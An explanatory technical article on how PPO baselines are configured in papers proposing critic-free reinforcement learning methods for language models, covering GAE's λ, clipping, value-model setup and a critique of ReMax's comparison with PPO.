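# How PPO Baselines Are Configured in Papers That Propose Critic-Free Algorithms

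## How PPO and critic-free methods train a language model

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it improves a program by running it, scoring the results and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became the usual choice for the reinforcement learning stage of chatbot training, where it trains two neural networks together. The policy is the language model itself, and the value model, also called the critic, predicts the reward still to come from a partly written response.

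Since 2023, a series of papers has proposed training without the value model. The best known of these critic-free methods, ReMax, RLOO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, estimate the expected reward from sampled responses or from averages instead. The usual argument is that the value model uses a lot of computing resources and adds little, and it is usually supported by a comparison in which the new method matches or beats a PPO run. But a PPO run has about a dozen settings of its own that someone has to choose.

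### The training loop and its rewards

All of these methods repeat the same loop. The policy receives a batch of prompts and samples one or more responses to each, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each sampled response is called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives each finished rollout a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely, and the loop starts again with the updated policy.

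The reward comes from either a reward model or an automatic check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences. In the standard pipeline described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's choices between responses, fit a reward model to those choices, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. The fitting step increases σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The scores are continuous and their scale is arbitrary. An automatic check might be a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lambert calls training with such checks reinforcement learning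 with verifiable rewards and treats it as the newest of the main post-training methods.

Either way, the reward normally arrives only when the response is complete. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use the name "Zero-Reward Assumption" for the convention that every token but the last earns nothing. A response of several hundred tokens therefore gets one reward, and the algorithm has to assign each token an amount of credit or blame. That amount is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token (or the whole response) was than expected.

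The simplest rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It raises the log-probability of every token in a response in proportion to the response's reward. The update points in the right direction on average, but it is noisy. For example, if all rewards are positive, it pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and pushes harder for the better ones. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way, but the reward failed to improve, which they attributed to the high variance of the gradient.

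The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the expected reward first. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided the estimate does not depend on which token the policy sampled. He et al. give the proof, which relies on the probabilities of all possible next tokens summing to 1. Raising one probability lowers others, so adding the same constant to the reward whichever token is sampled has no effect on the average gradient.

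The literature calls this quantity a "baseline", which is also the usual word for the older method in a comparison. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024), which brought RLOO to language models, uses the word both ways: RLOO "outperforms key baselines", one of which is PPO, and REINFORCE can use "unbiased baselines". From here on, "baseline" alone means the PPO run that a new method is compared with, and "subtracted reference reward" means the quantity subtracted from the reward.

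### PPO's clipped objective

Generating text is expensive, so PPO can take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token:

ρₜ = (probability of token t under the current policy) / (probability of token t under the policy that sampled it)

It then maximizes, averaged over tokens, the clipped objective

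min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

where Aₜ is the advantage and ε is the clipping range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards increases up to 0.12 and nothing beyond. If its advantage is negative, the objective rewards decreases down to 0.08 and nothing beyond. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. If a token with a negative advantage has drifted up to 0.15, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the gradient pulls the token back at full strength.

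Clipping matters only if the policy has changed since sampling. Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* that with one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always exactly 1 and clipping never activates. Splitting the batch into minibatches is enough to change this, because the update on the first minibatch changes the policy before the second is used.

### The value model and generalized advantage estimation

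The value model supplies the Aₜ in that formula. For each position in a response it outputs V(sₜ), its prediction of the reward still to come. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out the method that PPO uses to turn these predictions into advantages, known as GAE. It starts from the surprise at each step, meaning the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction:

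δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up the surprises from token t onwards with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discounting. The parameter λ also ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the advantages rely on observed reward, and lower values make them rely more on the value model's predictions.

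Suppose a response has three tokens and earns a final reward of 1, and the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.9 before the third. With γ = 1, the surprises are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. At λ = 0 these are the advantages, so the second token gets most of the credit. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the sum of its own surprise and all later ones. The intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the final reward minus the prediction before that token, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

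The λ = 0 estimate is better when the value model is accurate, because it credits the token that improved the response's expected reward and is unaffected by luck in later tokens. When the value model is wrong, the λ = 0 estimate is biased in a way that more data does not correct. At λ = 1, a poor value model adds noise but no bias. Schulman and colleagues note that lowering γ below 1 biases the gradient however accurate the value model is, while lowering λ does so only when the value model is inaccurate. How much a bad value model harms a PPO run therefore depends heavily on λ.

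PPO trains the value model by minimizing the squared error (V(sₜ) − target)², where the target at each position is the advantage plus the old prediction, made at sampling time. In the three-token example with λ = 1, all three targets are 1, the actual reward. With λ = 0 they are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and the first two are the value model's own predictions for the next position. Using these predictions as targets is called bootstrapping. Many implementations also clip the value loss. They compute the error a second time, with the new prediction held within a fixed distance of the old one, and use the larger of the two errors.

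Lambert lists two common ways to initialize a value model: copy the reward model, or copy the instruction-tuned model and add a new, random output layer. A copy of the reward model starts with predictions near the actual rewards. Using a random layer takes fewer resources but makes early training unstable. A project that scores answers with an automatic check may have no reward model to copy. Some teams therefore train the value model on responses from a fixed policy before they start updating the policy, a step called value warm-up.

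PPO uses a lot of memory, partly because the value model is usually about as large as the policy. For a policy of 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, Lambert puts each model copy at about 14 GB, and a PPO run with a reward model holds four copies: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen reference model. Training the value model also requires gradients and optimizer states, which take up far more memory than the weights. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the value model saved about 46% of GPU memory on a 7B model.

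### The KL penalty

The frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, keeps the policy from drifting into text that scores well but reads badly. In the form of PPO that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, set out, each token pays a charge of

β · log( probability under the policy / probability under the reference model )

and the last token also receives the response's reward. The charge takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β is its weight. Because PPO folds the charge into the reward, it passes through GAE, and the value model has to predict future charges along with the final score. GRPO, the method that Shao and colleagues propose in the same paper, adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, which keeps it out of the advantages.

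### Advantages without a value model

Critic-free methods have no value model to predict the reward, so each needs another source for the reference reward it subtracts. In what follows, R is the reward of a response, leaving aside the KL penalty.

- ReMax: A = R − (reward of the greedy response), where the greedy response is the one the policy writes when it always picks its most probable token.
- RLOO: A = R − (mean reward of the other sampled responses to the same prompt).
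- GRPO: A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation), where the group is all the sampled responses to the same prompt.
- REINFORCE++: A = (R − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation), where the batch covers all prompts. A variant for harder tasks subtracts the group mean first and then normalizes over the batch.

If four responses to one maths problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, RLOO subtracts from each reward the mean of the other three. That mean is 1/3 for each correct response, which gives an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For each wrong response the mean is 2/3, so the advantage is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3.

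Under GRPO the group mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are 1, −1, −1, 1. (Code often divides by the sample standard deviation, which is 0.577 here and gives ±0.87.) If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, both methods would give advantages of zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

GRPO subtracts the full group mean, which gives RLOO's advantage times a constant, 3/4 for a group of four. It then divides by the standard deviation, which changes from prompt to prompt. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question. If 32 of the 64 are correct, GRPO gives each correct one an advantage of 1 and RLOO gives it about 0.5. If only one is correct, GRPO gives it 7.9 and RLOO gives it 1. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

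That division also breaks the condition for an unbiased gradient, because the divisor depends on the reward of the response it scales. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list ReMax and RLOO as meeting their version of the condition and GRPO as failing it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, cite this bias as one reason for normalizing over the whole batch, where a single response hardly affects the divisor. They also object that the advantage explodes when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, because the standard deviation approaches zero. This seems overstated, since the numerator shrinks too and no advantage in a group of k responses can exceed the square root of k − 1, which is about 1.7 for four responses. However, trivial differences in reward can produce advantages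 as large as substantial ones do, so reward-model scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 produce practically the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

If 80% of all responses in the batch are correct, the batch mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. With batch normalization, the basic form of REINFORCE++ then gives the four responses advantages of 0.5, −2, −2 and 0.5. Nearly every response to a hard prompt gets −2, because nearly every one is wrong. The variant that subtracts the group mean first avoids this.

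All four methods give up the per-token estimate. Apart from the KL penalty, every token in a response receives the same advantage, including the sound early steps of a solution that fails on its last line. He et al. conjecture on theoretical grounds that PPO's token-by-token reference gives it an edge. Whether it has that edge in practice depends on how accurate the value model becomes, which depends on how it is trained.

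### Which settings remain

The table lists the settings that a PPO run must fix, with the illustrative ranges that Lambert gives for RLHF where he gives one.

| Setting | What it controls | Range in Lambert | Without a value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Reliance on observed reward or on value predictions | 0.95 | Gone |
| Discount γ | Weight of later rewards | – | Gone; in effect 1 |
| Clipping range ε | How far a token's probability can move for gain | 0.1–0.2 | Stays in GRPO and REINFORCE++ |
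| Value clipping | How far value predictions can move per batch | – | Gone |
| Value-loss weight | Share of the value loss in a combined loss | 0.5–1.0 | Gone |
| Policy learning rate | Step size for the policy | 0.000001–0.000005 | Stays |
| Value learning rate | Step size for the value model | – | Gone |
| Value initialization | Where the value model's weights start | – | Gone |
| Value warm-up | Value training before the policy moves | – | Gone |
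| Gradient steps per batch | Reuse of each batch, in passes and minibatches | 2–6 passes | Stays in GRPO and REINFORCE++ |
| Batch size | Prompts per round of sampling | 256–1,024 | Stays |
| KL weight β | Cost of leaving the reference model | 0.01–0.1 | Stays |

Methods that sample a group of responses add one setting, the size of the group.

Li and colleagues say that ReMax removes "more than 4 hyper-parameters", and they name the clipping range, the GAE coefficient λ, the value model's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. Only λ and the value learning rate belong to the value model. The clipping range and the number of passes come from reusing each batch for several gradient steps, so a PPO run can drop them by taking one step per batch. GRPO has no value model but keeps both in its formula. In the main DeepSeekMath run, however, the policy took a single update after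 each round of sampling, so by Lambert's reasoning the clipping range had no effect.

Hu and colleagues describe the group-mean variant of REINFORCE++ as formally equivalent to PPO with λ = 1 and γ = 1, with normalized rewards replacing the value model. Comparing this variant with a PPO baseline that uses a lower λ therefore changes both whether there is a value model and how much the advantages depend on its predictions.

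## Where default PPO settings come from and what they do on text

The most common PPO settings, λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, date from experiments on simulated robots between 2015 and 2017. The robots received a reward at every time step, and PPO took hundreds of gradient steps on each batch. A language model usually receives its reward at the end of a response, which makes λ = 0.95 risky on text. PPO also often takes only a few gradient steps per batch when training language models, so the choice of ε matters much less.

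### Simulated robots and Atari games

In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues tested different values of λ on a pole-balancing task and three tasks with simulated legged robots. They updated the policy with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor. The best results came from λ between 0.92 and 0.99 on pole balancing, and between 0.96 and 0.99 on two-legged walking. For a robot learning to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. Schulman and colleagues concluded that the best value usually lies between 0.9 and 0.99, and that λ = 0 causes too much bias.

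The walking robots received a reward for forward speed every hundredth of a second. GAE gives little weight to temporal-difference errors more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead, which is 20 steps, or a fifth of a second, for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96. A push of the leg probably changes the robot's speed within that time, so the observed rewards contain much of the evidence about whether the push was good.

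In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 for both robot tasks and Atari games, and reported no search over either parameter. They did search over ε, on seven robot tasks with three random seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, negative because of a single task. For Atari, they instead used ε = 0.1 and reduced it to zero over training.

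Clipping mattered a lot in these runs because PPO took multiple gradient steps on each batch. On the robot tasks, it made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 time steps in minibatches of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps. On Atari, it made three passes with four minibatches each, for a total of 12.

### How much such details decide

Two studies from 2020 examined how much results on simulated robots depend on such choices. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked at the claim that PPO beats TRPO. They found nine details in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as value clipping, reward scaling and a special network initialization. The TRPO runs used for comparison had none of them. Engstrom and colleagues then trained both algorithms with and without these details, averaging each result over at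 least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Extra code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

In the usual comparison, shown in the first two rows, PPO wins on all three tasks. When both algorithms have the extra details, PPO still leads on Walker2d, the two are about level on Hopper, and TRPO clearly wins on Humanoid, by 224 points. Engstrom and colleagues write that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the details are equal. That overstates the Humanoid result, but adding the details to TRPO raised its score there by 444 points, more than the gap between the two algorithms.

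Engstrom et al. also ran PPO without clipping, using settings tuned for it. It scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three tasks, somewhat below full PPO on the first two and level with it on Humanoid. The tuned policy learning rates were five to eight times lower than those of clipped PPO, and λ was between 0.85 and 0.925. The PPO paper had used the same learning rate for both versions. The two results are not directly comparable, because Engstrom et al. did not test the task that brought the unclipped version's average below zero in the PPO paper. Still, they suggest that a method can appear not to work when it is run with settings chosen for a competing method.

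Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a broader study in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, building more than 50 such choices into one program and training over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. For each group of related choices, they drew settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly what a researcher would get from the best of 20 tries. Among λ values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, they recommend 0.9. They suggest starting with ε at 0.25, since both lower and higher values did better on some tasks. The learning rate and the discount γ had strong effects. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer, a change that papers rarely mention, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%.

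Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that comparing algorithms from different code bases cannot show whether the algorithm or the code made the difference. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats the implementation as part of the algorithm for the same reason. The policies in both studies were tiny networks, typically with two layers of 64 units, so there is no particular reason to expect either the recommended values or the inherited defaults to suit a language model.

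### Defaults in language-model libraries

Most teams that train language models with PPO start from an existing library. Hugging Face's *ppo config* lists the PPO defaults for TRL, its library for this kind of training. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the open-source framework of the same name, gives the settings used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The verl library documents its settings in *Config Explanation*, and the verl values below are for version 0.4.1.

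| Setting | Robot tasks in the PPO paper | Language-model libraries |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 (TRL) |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 1 (TRL) |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl) |
| Value clipping | Only in OpenAI's code, with the same width as ε | 0.2 (TRL) |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0000005 (OpenRLHF), 0.000001 (verl) |
| Value learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000009 (OpenRLHF) |
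| Value warm-up | None | Policy frozen at first (OpenRLHF) |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 1 (OpenRLHF, verl) |
| Minibatches per pass | 32 | 8 (OpenRLHF), 4 (verl) |

The developers of these libraries changed several settings for text. They cut the policy's learning rate by a factor of 300 or more and the number of passes from ten to one. TRL's developers also raised γ to 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 tokens away would count for less than 1% of its value. But they kept λ at 0.95, which shrinks the direct effect of a distant reward even faster. The robot settings probably reached TRL through OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback, since Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation cites the code for two of those experiments.

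In OpenRLHF, Hu and colleagues handle the value model more carefully. They initialize it from the reward model's weights, set its learning rate to 18 times the policy's, and freeze the policy at first while the value model trains. These steps are part of their list of eleven techniques for stabilizing PPO. They mark a rival framework, Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, as lacking such techniques, but don't specify which of the eleven are missing. "PPO with the library's defaults" can therefore refer to quite different algorithms, depending on the library.

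### What λ does when the reward comes last

Suppose that γ = 1, that there is no KL penalty, and that the only reward is R, which arrives with the last token. Take a token d steps before the last one. Let V₀ be the value model's prediction just before that token, V₁ the prediction just after it, and so on up to V_d, the prediction just before the last token. Every surprise except the final one is then a difference between two neighbouring predictions, and the final one is R − V_d. Adding them up with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, and collecting terms, gives

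A = λᵈR + (1 − λ)(V₁ + λV₂ + … + λᵈ⁻¹V_d) − V₀

Because the weights add up to 1, the advantage is a weighted average of the actual reward R and the value model's later predictions, minus the model's prediction before the token. The actual reward has weight λᵈ. At λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.44 for a token 16 steps from the end, 0.006 at 100 steps, and about 7 × 10⁻¹² at 500 steps. In a 500-token response, the first 410 tokens each get less than 1% of their signal directly from the reward. The rest comes from the value model's predictions, mostly those for the next few dozen tokens. Raising λ to 0.99 increases the reward's weight to 0.37 at 100 steps, but only to 0.007 at 500 steps.

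None of this matters if the value model is accurate. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and an early token raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.6. The token's true advantage is 0.1, and an accurate value model predicts 0.5 before the token and 0.6 after it. At λ = 1, the estimated advantage is 0.5 when the answer is correct and −0.5 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.1 only over many responses. At λ = 0.95, the estimate depends mostly on the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. Those predictions may move up or down, but they average 0.6, so the estimated advantage also averages 0.1, usually with much less noise.

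If the value model has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 everywhere, every temporal-difference error except the last is zero, and a token d steps before the last has an advantage of λᵈ(R − 0.5). With λ = 1, every token of a correct response (R = 1) gets an advantage of 0.5, as it would under a critic-free method that subtracts a constant 0.5 from the reward. With λ = 0.95, the last token still gets 0.5, but the token 16 steps earlier gets 0.22 and the token 100 steps earlier gets 0.003. The policy then learns almost entirely from the ends of its responses, although the decisive steps of a solution may come near the start.

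Many implementations then rescale the advantages in each batch to unit variance, which makes the imbalance worse. If responses are 500 tokens long and half of them are correct, the last token's advantage has an absolute value of about 7 after rescaling. With λ = 1, it would be 1, the same as for every other token.

A value model that has learned a false pattern does more damage than one that has learned nothing. Suppose its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 whenever the word "therefore" appears and stays there, even though the word doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. With λ = 1, the advantage of "therefore" is 0.5 or −0.5 equally often, so it averages zero. With λ = 0.95 and several hundred tokens still to come, the advantage is about 0.1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the policy learns to write "therefore" more often, however large the batch.

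Training can correct the error, but λ may also slow the correction. When the value model's targets also depend on λ, the target for an early position consists almost entirely of the model's own later predictions, so corrections have to spread backwards from the end of the response over many updates. Researchers can separate the two uses of λ by training the value model on the final reward and keeping a lower λ for the policy. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues fitted the value model to observed rewards and noticed no difference when they tried targets based on λ, but their robot tasks gave a reward at every step.

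When the KL penalty is part of the reward, each token's penalty is applied immediately, so it counts at full weight for that token and at nearly full weight for the tokens just before it. At λ = 0.95 with an uninformative value model, an early token therefore receives the penalty for drifting from the reference model but almost none of the reward at the end of the response that might justify the drift.

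The accuracy of value models on text therefore matters. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared value predictions with the true chance of solving maths problems. They found the predictions biased, and barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Their own method replaces the value model with extra sampled continuations, so a poor value model suited their argument, but they did search PPO's settings extensively. They tried λ between 0.95 and 1 and found that λ = 1 worked best. That is above the range that worked best on most of the robot tasks, as expected from the derivation when responses are long and the value model is inaccurate. DeepSeek has since measured the effect of λ directly on the MATH benchmark, and VAPO, a PPO variant, sets λ according to the length of the response.

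Setting λ = 1 avoids the bias, but the value model then only supplies a reference reward for each position, and PPO no longer uses the model's later predictions to credit individual tokens. A PPO baseline with this setting therefore loses much of what could distinguish PPO from a critic-free method.

### Why clipping seldom acts

ε matters much less on text. Clipping never acts on the first gradient step of a batch, so ε makes no difference when each batch gets only one step. For example, the test command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL 1.9.0 takes one step per batch, because it makes one pass over each batch in a single minibatch.

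With two steps, clipping can act only on the second, and at ε = 0.2 only on tokens whose probability the first step changed by more than 20%. Such changes are uncommon at the usual learning rates of about one millionth. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, which is hundreds of times less than in the robot experiments. A language model's far larger number of parameters partly offsets this, but its probabilities still change little per step. Many tokens also cannot reach the upper limit, because a probability above 0.83 cannot grow by 20% without exceeding 1. Text contains many nearly certain tokens, such as the second half of a long word.

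Clipping matters more when PPO takes more gradient steps per batch or uses a high learning rate, so runs with either may still depend on ε. The OpenRLHF settings give 8 steps per batch, verl's defaults give 4, and Kazemnejad and colleagues took 16. Even with clipping, ratios can move outside the clipping range, because clipping removes the gradient that would push a ratio further out but does not pull the ratio back. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios in their robot runs repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε. Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much clipping matters for language models by switching it off in RLHF.

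### Value clipping and a badly initialized critic

Value clipping looks similar to policy clipping but causes a different problem. The value loss is the larger of the plain and the clipped squared error. Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 3 and the clip width is 0.2. As the new prediction rises from 0 to 0.2, both errors fall equally. Beyond 0.2, the clipped error stays at 2.8² and is the larger of the two, so the gradient is zero and moving closer to the target doesn't reduce the loss until the next batch.

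A value model with a new, random output layer starts with predictions near 0, while reward-model scores can easily average 3. If value clipping limits the change in predictions to 0.2 per batch, the model needs about 15 batches to reach the right level, unless a single large step carries it past the limit. In practice it may need more, because with λ below 1 the targets for early tokens are close to its own mistaken predictions. Meanwhile, the policy is already learning from those predictions. The problem is much smaller with rewards of 0 and 1. If half the answers are correct, the value model has to rise only from 0 to 0.5, which takes three batches. If its learning rate is so low that predictions move by less than 0.2 per batch anyway, value clipping has no effect.

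The effect of a width of 0.2 therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. OpenAI's robot code divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which gave a fixed width some justification. The evidence for value clipping is poor even on robots, where Andrychowicz and colleagues found that every width they tried, from 0.001 to 1, did worse than no value clipping. Value clipping need not ruin a run on text, since Kazemnejad and colleagues kept a width of 0.2 in their tuned PPO, with rewards of 0 and 1. The risk is greater in RLHF when the reward model's outputs are unscaled and the value model starts with a random output layer. Starting the value model from the reward model's weights, or holding the policy fixed while the value model learns, as in OpenRLHF, removes most of that risk.

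## ReMax: a PPO comparison with no reported tuning

Li and colleagues released ReMax in October 2023 and presented it at ICML in 2024. In their experiments, ReMax reached about the same reward as PPO using less memory and time. They tried several settings for ReMax and for a third method, but don't report doing the same for PPO.

### The argument that PPO does not fit the task

Li and colleagues see two uses for a value model in ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes better use of the data when the environment is random, and it predicts long-term reward without having to play every episode to the end. They argue that RLHF has three properties that make both uses unnecessary:

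- Fast simulation: for models under 10 billion parameters, writing and scoring a response usually takes no more than 3 seconds.
- Deterministic transitions: the next state is just the old text plus the new token, and the reward model always gives the same text the same score.
- Whole-response rewards: the intermediate rewards are all zero, so the task is close to making a single decision.

Fast simulation is a good reason to estimate the expected reward by sampling, at least for short responses. The argument from determinism is weaker because it leaves out the randomness of the policy. After the policy generates the first line of an answer, the reward still depends on the remaining tokens it samples, and an accurate value model removes much of that noise. When intermediate rewards are zero, REINFORCE loses nothing by ignoring them, but PPO then depends entirely on the value model to distinguish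 good tokens from bad ones within a response.

ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy response. For one-token responses with two possible tokens and positive rewards, Li and colleagues prove that this makes the gradient less noisy as long as the better token has a probability of at most one half. Above that, it can make the gradient noisier. Subtracting the expected reward, which a perfect value model would supply, is guaranteed to help up to a probability of two thirds. So even in this simple example, the greedy response is a convenient substitute for a good value model but doesn't improve on it. The case for ReMax therefore has to rest on its lower use of computing resources, or on how bad value models are in practice.

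### How they set up PPO

The main experiment used Meta's Llama-2-7B and full-hh-rlhf, a dataset released by Anthropic of human choices between chatbot responses. Li and colleagues built ReMax on DeepSpeed-Chat and used that framework's PPO as the baseline. The table shows what they report about the settings.

| Setting | PPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| KL weight β | 0.1 | 0.1, with four values tried in an ablation |
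| Passes over each batch | 1 | 1 |
| λ | Not stated | Not used |
| Clipping range ε | Not stated | Not used |
| Separate value learning rate | Not stated | Not used |
| Value warm-up | Not stated | Not used |

The README of Li and colleagues' code doesn't give the missing values either, but it describes the code as "heavily based on" DeepSpeed-Chat. The paper lists changes to DeepSpeed-Chat's padding, its losses for the two earlier training stages, and its text generation. PPO therefore probably ran with DeepSpeed-Chat's own values for λ and ε. It probably also used value clipping, which is in the DeepSpeed-Chat loss code reproduced in a Chinese-language blog post, *全面解读PPO算法*.

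A footnote in the December 2023 version of the paper comes closest to an explanation. Li and colleagues write that all methods shared common settings such as the learning rate, and that the competing methods used "tuned algorithm-specific hyper-parameters from previous literature". They don't say which literature. Settings tuned by others may work well, but only if the model, the rewards and the response lengths were similar.

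The most important missing value is λ. PPO's responses averaged 132 tokens in the December 2023 version of the paper. If λ was 0.95, as in many libraries, the reward model's score had a weight of about 0.1% in the advantage of the first token of a response that long, and nearly everything else came from the value model. An inaccurate value model could then have hurt PPO, but this is less of a concern if the value model started as a copy of the reward model, as in DeepSpeed-Chat's example run. The clipping range probably mattered little, since PPO made only one pass over each batch.

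Using the same learning rate of one millionth for both methods could favour either one, because the best rate can differ a lot between algorithms. It did between clipped and unclipped PPO in the robot experiments of Engstrom and colleagues.

The shared KL weight is a more specific problem, because the two methods applied the penalty differently. ReMax used what Li and colleagues call a one-step penalty, which penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference model. PPO used a full-step penalty, which also penalizes a token for the departures of all later tokens. When Li and colleagues tried the full-step penalty in ReMax, it restrained the policy more strongly, and they had to cut β from 0.1 to 0.01 to get comparable performance. The same factor of ten may not apply to PPO, whose value model can predict and subtract part of the later penalties. Still, PPO may well have trained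 under a heavier penalty than ReMax, despite the equal weights.

The figures in the December 2023 version fit this suspicion. Both methods reached an average reward of 5.13, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 4.68 before reinforcement learning to 5.30 under PPO and 6.15 under ReMax. Without a PPO run at another β, it is unclear whether a lower β would have raised PPO's reward or only its perplexity.

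Li and colleagues did report tuning for the third method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on human choices, without a reward model. In December 2023 they set DPO's own parameter, β, to the recommended value of 0.1. For the ICML version they tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and kept 0.05 because it worked best. They also ran ReMax with four KL weights from 0.01 to 0.2, under both forms of the penalty. Those runs were an ablation, and the main comparison kept the KL weight at 0.1, so ReMax didn't necessarily gain from them. But Li and colleagues could see from them how ReMax responds to the KL weight, and the paper reports no comparable runs for PPO.

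### Equal rewards and a small lead in win rate

In the ICML version, PPO and ReMax have similar reward curves. The reward model agreed with human choices only 63% of the time, so Li and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 picks the better of two responses. Against the model before reinforcement learning, ReMax won on 81.4% of the instructions and PPO on 78.3%.

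The lead of 3.1 points amounts to about 25 instructions. For a win rate p on n instructions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.4 points for ReMax and 1.5 for PPO. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.4² + 1.5²), or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly −1 to 7, so the lead could easily be chance. However, both models answered the same instructions and faced the same opponent, so their wins are probably positively correlated, which would make the standard error smaller. A correlation of about 0.4 would make the lead borderline significant.

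This calculation covers only the choice of instructions. A different random seed in training could also shift the win rates. Li and colleagues say they used three seeds for Llama-2-7B and saw no significant difference between them, although the notes on the reward curves list five seeds.

The December 2023 version contains stronger evidence for ReMax. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 judged ReMax's response better than PPO's on 512 of the 805 instructions (63.6%), far too many to be chance. But ReMax's responses were about a third longer than PPO's on the full-hh-rlhf test prompts (178 tokens against 132), and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when judging. Li and colleagues attribute the extra length to a bias in the reward model's training data. That bias affected both methods, though, and a heavier KL penalty would have held PPO closer to the starting model's average of 90 tokens. Some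 of ReMax's advantage may therefore come from the KL setting rather than the algorithm.

### Where the savings come from

Li and colleagues calculated the 46% memory saving rather than measuring it. For Llama-2-7B, with a batch of eight sequences of 512 tokens, they count about 147 GB for each network being trained: 13 GB of weights, 13 GB of gradients, 75 GB of optimizer states and 46 GB of activations. Each frozen network adds only its 13 GB of weights, so PPO's four networks need 319 GB and ReMax's three need 172 GB. The calculation leaves out the techniques that real runs use to spread or move this load, but the saving doesn't depend on any PPO setting except the size of the value model, so better tuning of PPO wouldn't reduce it. In a small experiment with GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model, measured memory use was 37 GB for PPO and 15 GB for ReMax.

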